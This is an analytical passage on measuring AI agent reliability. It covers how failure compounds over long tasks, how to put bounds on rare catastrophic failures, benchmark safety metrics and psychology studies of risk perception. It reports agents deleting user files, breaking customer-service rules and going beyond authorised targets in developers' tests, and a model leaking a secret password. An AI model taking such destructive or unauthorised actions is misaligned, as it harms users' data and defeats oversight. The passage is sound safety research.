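Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, set out to measure how success falls with length. They ran ten models with openly available weights, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to the much larger DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by how long a person would need. After three attempts at each task under two different set-ups, they had 23,392 completed runs. With the standard set-up, the average success rates were:

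| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues concluded that success rates fall faster than compounding predicts. For the comparison, they counted a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so compounding predicts 33% on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the predicted rate on medium tasks was 28.6% and the actual rate was 12.1%.

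That is true of many of the models, but the published scores don't support it as a general rule. By the same arithmetic, six of the ten models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, one of them barely, and only two did on long tasks. The three strongest, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, beat the prediction at both lengths. The results also depend heavily on the multiplier. A long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one, and if the multiplier is six instead of four, every model beats the prediction on long tasks.

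The multiplier should be the ratio of the agent's steps, which can differ greatly from the ratio of human times. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This difference probably explains why the average stopped falling at the longest tasks. Between the shortest and longest groups, scores that give credit for partial work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

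Some of the decline may have little to do with accumulating errors. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long ones before completing the first part of the task. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but a run that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate them. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

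Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided this difficulty by using artificial tasks with a known number of steps. Nine models had to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, edit a short text, and look up the links of a hidden chain one at a time. The models ranged from one with 1.2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all well behind today's best. Across 10,664 runs, steady compounding fitted the results better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

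Within the longer runs, however, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal's conclusion that the hazard rises doesn't follow from this drop, because the hazard is the chance of a first failure among runs that are still intact, and these averages include runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover from an error, so the share of broken runs grows over time. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of a first error at each of 24 steps and got every step after that error wrong, its average accuracy would still fall from 80% in the first third to 35% in the last.

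The hidden-chain task offers better evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B found the end of 87% of chains with eight links. If the hazard per link were constant, it would have found the end of 76% of chains with sixteen links, but it found only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% with eight links to zero with sixteen. This evidence is limited, though. Judging by the scores, each model made only about 15 attempts at each length, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with sixteen links (33%) than with four (7%).

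Mittal's forecasts for other benchmarks are harder to use. One is 42% success on eight-step tasks, supposedly based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

### What breaks the formula

The yearly example assumes that actions fail independently, that all actions are equally dangerous, that there are no checks, and that failures can't be reversed. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, but that doesn't always make the risk higher than the example suggests.

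Failures often cluster on the same tasks. According to figures Zhao cites from METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. τ-bench, an older benchmark of customer-service tasks, gave a similar result. According to Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the 25% figure would have been 2%.

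If the error rate per step stays the same, correlated errors make long tasks less likely to fail, because errors that cluster in some runs leave more of the others clean. Khanal and colleagues argue the opposite, that correlation makes long tasks much more likely to fail. Suppose an agent with an average catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 actions always fails in bursts of ten, as when one bad script wrecks ten folders. The average user still suffers 0.73 catastrophic actions a year, but only 7% of users suffer any. However errors cluster, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year can't exceed the expected number of catastrophic actions, $np$, which makes the limit 73% here.

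Risk also varies between users. If a tenth of users faced a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and everyone else faced none, the average rate would still be 1 in 100,000. But nearly everyone in that tenth would have a catastrophe within a year, so about 10% of all users would have one instead of 52%. Craig's loss depended on the links on his own disk, so he could have learned little about his risk from an average across all users.

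The danger also varies from one action to the next. With a separate chance $p_i$ for each action, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx 1-e^{-\sum p_i}$$

Suppose 195 of the 200 daily actions only read or search, and cannot do harm. For the average to be 1 in 100,000, each of the other five must carry a 1 in 2,500 chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in a year is still 52%, but the number of actions is now a poor guide to it. Doubling the number of searches would add no risk, but letting the agent start paying bills might add a lot. In practice, the two kinds of action are never fully separate, since an agent that misreads an invoice can then pay the wrong person.

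A reviewer who caught nine in ten catastrophic actions before they took effect would lower the rate from 1 in 100,000 actions to 1 in a million, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 52% to 7%. A second reviewer would lower the yearly chance to 0.7% if they caught nine in ten of the catastrophic actions the first missed. They would add no protection against harmful commands that looked innocent to both reviewers.

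An agent that books the wrong train can notice the mistake, cancel the booking and still complete the task, so a model that treats every error as fatal will underestimate how often agents succeed. Ord took the good fit of the constant-hazard model as a hint that agents of the time were bad at correcting themselves. Catastrophic actions, by contrast, can seldom be undone. The simple formula therefore suits catastrophes better than it suits the task failures that researchers have used to test it, but it still lacks a measured value of $p$.

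### Failed tasks and catastrophes

Benchmark failure rates overstate the risk of catastrophe because they also count minor failures. The models in Khanal and colleagues' study failed nearly half of the longest tasks. In most failures, though, the agent gives up, runs out of steps or produces a table with a missing column, and the user loses only some time.

Khanal and colleagues gave each run a fresh copy of its files and compared the result with tests or reference answers. An agent that stopped halfway and one that deleted everything in the folder could both score zero. A successful run can hide a catastrophe as well. If an agent renumbered Baude's pages perfectly and deleted the syllabus along the way, a test that looked only at page numbers would pass it. The chance of a catastrophe in a run therefore has two parts:

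$$P(C) = P(F)\,P(C \mid F) + P(S)\,P(C \mid S)$$

where $C$ is a catastrophe, $F$ a failed task and $S$ a successful one. Benchmarks measure $P(F)$ and $P(S)$. They usually leave out how often a failed or successful run does irreversible harm, and these chances can differ between agents by far more than the success rates do.

A timid agent might fail half its tasks but do irreversible harm in only one of every 100,000 failed runs. A bolder agent might fail just 5% of its tasks but do irreversible harm in one of every 1,000 failed runs. The bolder agent would look ten times more reliable on a benchmark of task completion, but even if successful runs did no harm, it would cause 50 catastrophes per million runs, compared with five for the timid agent.

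No one has shown that real agents follow this pattern, but one result from Khanal and colleagues is a reason to keep it in mind. They looked for "meltdowns", stretches in which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorganised. On the longest tasks, these occurred in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, while most of the weaker models had none. They think stronger models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes get out of control. A disorganised stretch isn't a catastrophe and may only reflect varied work, but the result suggests that success rates and erratic behaviour can rise together.

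Users also give better agents more to do. If a developer cut the catastrophe rate from 1 in 100,000 actions to 1 in a million, and users responded by delegating ten times as many actions of the same kind, each user's chance of a catastrophe within a year would still be 52%.

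## Measuring failures that almost never happen

The yearly risks calculated above all depend on the failure rate. This rate is hard to measure when most tests end without a failure, but we can still calculate how much we learn from a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a catastrophic failure. If its true failure rate per run is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean record is unlikely if the rate is high, so we can look for the rate at which its chance drops to 5%:

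$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With the earlier approximation $1-p \approx e^{-p}$, this gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure.

For a user with 200 clean runs, the bound is 1.5%, or one failure in 67 runs. The agent may be far safer, but 200 runs are too few to show it. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 82% of its users will have a clean first 200, compared with 99.8% if it fails once in 100,000. A user who has had no trouble can hardly tell these two agents apart, although one fails 100 times as often as the other.

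A tester who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean runs. After one failure, the upper bound on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$ for $n$ runs, so the tester needs about 470,000 runs in total. An agent that fails once in a million runs, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs.

Some industries aim for much lower rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing through flights alone that an aircraft design meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers in such fields must also work out how each part could fail, and nuclear regulators model thousands of potential failures in a reactor.

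### When a clean record misleads

The bound applies only to runs like the ones in the test. Suppose the tester's 300,000 runs all used ordinary folders, but 1 in 1,000 real requests involves a folder with hidden links like those on Craig's disk. If the agent fails on a tenth of those requests, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the tester's bound. More runs on ordinary folders would lower the bound and make it more misleading.

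Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as METR's data showed, so a tester who does 300 tasks 1,000 times each has less evidence than 300,000 independent runs would provide. In the extreme case, where every attempt at a task ends the same way, the tester has only 300 independent results and an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Strictly speaking, updating the model also resets the count to zero. If the user's agent switched models after 150 of those 200 clean runs, only the last 50 apply to the new model, and its bound is 6%. The earlier runs are still some evidence, since successive models often behave alike, but it takes testing to find out how alike. The bound is also valid only if the user notices every failure. If they would notice only half, it doubles.

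A company can pool its users' records. A million users with 200 runs each produce 200 million runs, which is plenty to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 if the company can tell which deleted folders had no other copy.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, developed a framework for testing agents on more than their success rate. It has twelve metrics in four dimensions:

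- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it gets right;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

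They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers, and dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The safety scores rely on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which checks the record of each run against a list of rules. On τ-bench, for example, the agent must not cancel a booking without the customer's consent, refund the wrong amount or skip an identity check. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, with data loss and destructive operations at the top. These ratings determine the severity weights mentioned earlier (0.25 to 1), and only the worst violation in each run counts. An agent that destroys a customer's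 data therefore loses only four times as many points as one that makes a minor slip, which is a small difference to someone who has lost important work.

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, shows why the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score. It broke a rule in 64% of its airline runs, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its overall reliability score was still 0.70, largely because it handled faults and rewordings well. Including safety as a fourth equal part would have lowered the score only to 0.66.

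Newer models broke far fewer rules. The table compares Haiku with two OpenAI models, using Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation | Average severity of violations (0.25 to 1) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 64.1% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 5.1% | 0.625 | 0.97 |
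| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The percentages match whole numbers out of 78, which would mean three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If so, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs and GPT-5.2 in four, a difference of one run. Five violations in 78 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%. All three models have an average severity above 0.5, which is possible only if at least one violation by each received the top weight, so the judge must have found a severe violation by each model.

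Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the two benchmarks. Across the 15 models, 67% to 99% of runs were free of violations, and safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

For an earlier set of models, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists violation-free rates from 67% to 99%, while Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* lists rates from 95% to 100%, with no violations at all for three models. GAIA tasks mostly involve looking things up, so they give an agent fewer chances to do damage. Even if every run were independent, five violation-free runs of all 165 tasks would still be consistent with a violation rate of 1 in 275.

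Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge can be unreliable, which matters more as failures become rarer. If an agent commits a severe violation in 1 of every 100,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags 1 of every 1,000 clean runs, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real violation. Their framework can distinguish an agent that breaks rules in 5% of runs from one that does so in 60%, but it cannot measure a rate thousands of times lower.

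Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them when it has failed. The researchers asked each model how confident it was after it finished a task. On τ-bench, most models' answers were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### Estimating losses beyond those observed

Flood engineers have to plan for floods larger than any on record, so they fit a curve to the largest floods they have seen and extend it. The same method can work for an agent's losses. Above a high threshold $u$, the sizes of many kinds of loss approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

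$$P(X > u + x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $X$ is the loss, $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses get larger. When $\xi$ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$.

The answer depends heavily on $\xi$. Suppose 1% of runs lose more than 50 dollars, and those losses average 150 dollars. With $\xi = 0$, a loss above 1,000 dollars occurs about once in 1.3 million runs. With $\xi = 0.5$ and the same average, it occurs about once in 11,000. Only the few largest losses help a tester choose between these values. The method also assumes that catastrophes are larger versions of losses already seen, but deleting a photo library is a different kind of failure from booking the wrong train.

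Another approach is to report the average loss in the worst cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. Of the two imaginary agents from earlier, one loses 1 dollar on every run and the other loses 10,000 dollars on one run in 10,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of runs is 1 dollar for the first and 100 dollars for the second. This measure describes the tail better than an overall average does, but it still requires enough data. A tester who ran the second agent 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no losses, and would then estimate its worst-case average as zero.

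Testers can also include more of the dangerous situations in their tests and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose one real request in 1,000 involves a folder with hidden links, and the agent destroys files in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests would probably produce no failures. If half of the 10,000 tests used folders with hidden links, the tester would see about 100 failures, a rate of 1%. These folders would be 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so the tester would divide the 1% by 500 to get the real rate of 1 in 50,000.

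This works only if the tester suspects that links are dangerous and knows how often users' folders contain them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. That is less of a worry for file deletion, because the agent can work on disposable copies.

### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

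Schwarzer and Niekum start from a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method scores each test input by how close the model came to failing, for example by the probability it assigned to a harmful response. These scores are informative even if no failure occurs. For a personal agent, a similar score might be the probability that it issues a particular delete command.

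The method takes the highest scores, usually the top ten, and fits a straight line to them. If $S(\tau)$ is the fraction of inputs that score above $\tau$, the line is

$$\ln S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one input in $n$ should exceed:

$$\hat{Q}(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For example, if the line rises two points between the 1-in-100 input and the 1-in-1,000 input, the forecast adds another two points for each further tenfold drop in frequency.

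This works only if the line stays straight well beyond the test data and if the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when either assumption fails. They tested it on toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the highest score in the larger set.

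Their solution is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents deployment. Each time, they fit the line to the small group, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. But an adjustment can also reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

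In the main language-model experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, so a test group of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

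The advantage was smaller in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for better performance. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. On the real toxic messages, a version of the method that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of messages.

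This research does not yet provide a forecast for personal agents. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and the risk scores came from the first word of a reply or from moves in a simple game. The method was tested only on the kinds of input used to train it, so it may not help with dangers that nobody thought to include. It also forecasts the risk from the riskiest single input, not how many users will lose their files.

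### Destructive actions in developers' tests

AI companies publish some results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live production systems. OpenAI published a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a larger simulation based on tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex.

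| What the developer counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on Anthropic's destructive-action test | Test cases | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | Test cases with difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Flags for more severe misaligned behaviour | More than 54,000 simulated Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol |

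Mythos Preview's 0.8% is the rate of destructive actions in the test's situations. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would need to know how often real users' requests create similar situations. If one request in ten does, the rate is 1 in 1,250 runs. If one in 1,000 does, it is 1 in 125,000. The 0.8% is also less certain if it comes from fewer test cases. One failure in 125 cases and 80 in 10,000 both come to 0.8%, but the 95% upper bounds are about 3.8% and 1%.

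By the rule of three, GPT-6 Astra's 0% would put an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate if the test had 100 independent cases, and 0.3% if it had 1,000. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends, partly because a developer can train away the behaviour a test looks for without fixing related behaviour that it doesn't cover. OpenAI based this test on an earlier security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated that incident, as saying he did "not find it encouraging" that specific bad behaviours had gone from common to almost absent.

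The Codex simulation is the largest of these tests, and if it had produced no failures, the bound would be about 1 in 18,000. But the published result is a ratio, so it would be the same whether the flags fell from 2,000 to 1,000 or from two to one. A flag also doesn't necessarily mean a loss, and people at an AI company set the tasks.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to cause the harms closest to this subject, such as data loss and unauthorised transactions, but users can't tell from that comparison how likely a loss is. Anthropic also gives its overall risk assessments in words rather than numbers. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers large-scale harm from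 AI systems, so a user can't convert it into the chance of losing a folder.

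## Experiments on how people judge rare large losses

Developers rarely tell users how likely a serious loss is, so users must judge the danger from what they read and from what happens when they use the agent. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call these two ways of learning "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". Psychologists have compared the two mostly in experiments that use small gambles for money. People's judgments differ enough between the two that the same person could fear an agent after reading its failure rate and ignore the danger after using it for a month.

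### Odds that people read

In the usual experiment on risky choice, the researcher states every outcome and its probability, and participants pick an option. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave the best-known account of such choices. People choose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability:

$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

Here $V$ is how attractive an option is, $v(x_i)$ is how good or bad outcome $x_i$ seems, and $w(p_i)$ is the weight that outcome gets. People overweight unlikely outcomes and underweight likely ones. On the curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, a loss with a 1% probability gets a weight of about 4%. Researchers infer these weights from choices, so a person can overweight a loss without misjudging its probability. Someone who knows the chance is 1% can still pay well over the expected loss to avoid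 it.

The theory is less clear about very small probabilities, which Kahneman and Tversky thought people either overweight or ignore. An experiment on insurance points towards ignoring them. Participants in a farm management game could insure against five natural hazards. The expected loss was 495 dollars for every hazard, and every policy cost 500 dollars. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, give the results:

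| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1,980 dollars | 73% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,950 dollars | 49% |
| 1 in 20 | 9,900 dollars | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 49,500 dollars | 45% |
| 1 in 500 | 247,500 dollars (the whole farm) | 33% |

The last policy was not the most popular, as we would expect if people simply gave extra weight to rare losses. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people can worry about only so many things, and that they ignore threats whose probability is close to zero. A user who reads that an agent causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions might therefore ignore the risk instead of giving it extra weight.

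### Odds that people learn by sampling

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, split 100 students at the Technion in Israel into two groups and gave both the same gambles. One group read the odds. The other saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

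One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking.

Only 25 students in each group faced this problem, so the percentages represent 9 and 18 people. The stakes were also small, with 32 points worth 64 cents. But in the other five problems, too, the samplers gave less weight to the rare outcome than the readers did. The average difference was 36 percentage points, and only one of the six differences was small enough to be due to chance. The same thing happened with gains, where the rare outcome was getting nothing. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4, 36% of the readers and 88% of the samplers took the gamble.

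The median student clicked only 15 times across the two buttons. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. In the gamble with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) chose the gamble, fairly close to the 36% among students who had read the odds. Much of the reversal therefore came from which outcomes the samplers happened to see.

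### Why experience misleads a perfect observer

People with flawless memory and judgement would run into the same problem. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophic failure on 1 run in 1,000, and 1,000 people each make 200 independent runs. They notice every failure and forget nothing. As in the earlier calculation, most would still have a clean record. All 1,000 records would look roughly like this:

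| Failures in 200 runs | Users out of 1,000 | Failure rate in the user's own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | zero |
| One | 164 | 1 in 200 |
| Two or more | 17 | 1 in 100 or higher |

The failure rate averaged over all 1,000 records is correct, but each user's record covers only 200 runs, so it can't show a rate of 1 in 1,000. About 82% of users have seen no failures, and the other 18% have seen a rate at least five times too high.

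A careful user who has seen no failures would still not conclude that the risk is zero. Suppose she initially thinks the agent is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 runs or once in 100,000. After 200 clean runs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lowers the probability of the higher failure rate only from 50% to 45%. A single failure in those runs would raise it to about 99%, but few users would see one. Most users therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from their own experience.

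Users who suffer a catastrophic failure may also stop using the agent. If they all leave, a survey asking only current users how dangerous the agent seems would miss everyone who had experienced such a failure, whatever the failure rate.

People who know agents only from the news have the opposite problem. They may have read about failures such as William Baude's syllabus, but they have not seen the successful runs around them. Slovic and colleagues made the same point about nuclear power, where few people have direct experience of a plant running safely and the press reports breakdowns more than ordinary days.

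### Rare events that people have seen

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the description-experience gap came from sampling error. Barron and Ursino (2013) address this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If bad luck in sampling explains the whole gap, showing users an accurate record of many runs should be enough to help them, but it might not change their choices if they also give too little weight to rare events that they have seen.

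*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, far below the 36 points in the 2004 experiment. It nearly vanished when both options were risky and was about 20 points when one was certain. In choices with a certain option, rarer outcomes produced larger gaps.

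Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap, but not the only one. When participants decided how long to sample, the median was 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. In studies where experimenters required a large fixed number of draws or arranged the draws to match the true odds, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with results from 3.5 to 26.1. The studies and gambles were different, so this doesn't mean that better samples widened the gap. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 trials in which people's samples happened to come close to the true odds. In these trials, the gap persisted in five of the six gambles that had enough data to examine separately.

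One possible reason is that people give less weight to older outcomes. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. If so, a failure long ago would count for less than a recent string of successes. The evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that recent draws had more influence, nine found no difference, and two found that early draws had more.

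*The reversed description-experience gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, 2016) goes further and reports, from two reanalyses and three new experiments, that the gap reverses after controlling for sampling biases. The type of gamble may explain part of the disagreement. In Wulff and colleagues' collection, choices between two risky options showed hardly any gap on the simpler of its two measures, and more than half of those choices came from this study and one other. The effect of small samples is well established, but the extra underweighting of rare events that people have seen seems to depend on the kind of choice they face.

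The gap was largest when people chose between a risk and something fairly safe. Someone deciding whether to let an agent sort her photographs or do it herself faces a similar choice, though she might also delete the wrong folder. Someone choosing between two agents is comparing two risks, and the experiments give less reason to expect a gap there.

### Differences between gambles and agents

*The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes that most research of this kind uses a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback. The results apply to agents only if users learn about failures in roughly the way the students did. The students saw the outcome of each click at once, whereas a user may take months to discover that a file is missing. The odds for each button also stayed the same, while an agent's odds of failure can change with an update.

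The students lost only time by sampling, whereas an agent's users learn about catastrophes by suffering them. This difference may not affect the result much. In a preliminary comparison, Wulff and colleagues found a gap of similar size in experiments where every draw counted for money, at least when one option had a certain outcome.

The probabilities are harder to match. Hertwig and colleagues' rare events had chances between 2.5% and 20%, and a catastrophe on 1 run in 1,000 is 25 times rarer than the rarest of them. The sampling effect follows from arithmetic, so it must be stronger at that rate unless users make vastly more runs. How people weigh such rare events after seeing one is a psychological question, and extending the trend from the gambles would be a guess. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying participants according to their choices altered the gap, but extending that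 result from a loss of 64 cents to the loss of 15 years of family photographs would also be a guess.

### Small risks that add up

An agent's risk per action can be tiny while its risk per year is large, and the risk of car travel accumulates in the same way. Using American figures from the 1960s and 1970s, Slovic and colleagues estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million killed someone in the car and 1 in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. If trips are independent, the formula used earlier for agents gives a person who makes 40,000 trips (800 a year for 50 years) about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury and a 1% chance of death.

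They tested whether this longer view would change people's minds. The 79 participants had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. Their median age was 21, and most were students. Half read the odds for a single trip and half for 40,000 trips.

| | Single-trip odds | 40,000-trip odds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the information to change their own use of seat belts | 10% | 39% |
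| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

However, the two groups read different arguments as well as different odds. The single-trip group read that the risk was so small that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the other group read that the risk was so high that wearing one was "quite important". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from the numbers. It also measured what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that people would keep to their good intentions after many more safe trips. Each trip without an accident rewards a driver for not wearing a belt, just as each harmless run of an agent rewards a user for not making a backup.

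Four years later, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) ran a larger test, reported in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*. They assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard announcements saying that one in three people would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime of driving. A sixth group watched a seat belt advertisement that didn't mention the odds, a seventh watched one about drunk driving, and the eighth got no message. The researchers also checked whether participants wore their seat belts.

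Observed belt use rose sharply during the study, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had caused it. Self-reports were more favourable to the lifetime odds, with 31% of people who got them on both television and radio saying they wore belts more often, compared with 6% of people who got no message. However, 14% of people who watched the drunk-driving advertisement also said so, about the same as in the two groups that got the lifetime odds by radio alone (11% and 14%). The groups also did not differ reliably in how much they changed their minds about whether accidents were too unlikely to make seat belts worth the trouble, which was the belief the lifetime odds were meant to change.

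Participants in both studies received the combined risk already calculated, so the results don't show whether people can combine small risks unaided. This would be harder for agent users than for drivers, because most drivers have some idea how many trips they make, but few people know whether their agent took 20 actions yesterday or 2,000. Someone told that the risk is 1 in 100,000 per action can't work out a yearly risk without knowing how many actions the agent takes. A figure for accumulated risk would have to assume a pattern of use, and it would be too low for anyone who later gave the agent more to do.

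### After an algorithm makes a mistake

After an agent fails, its user has to decide whether to keep using it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied a similar decision about a statistical forecasting model. In the first of its five studies, 361 people at a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted from their applications how well business students had done. One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Another made 15 predictions themselves, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus of up to 10 dollars would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

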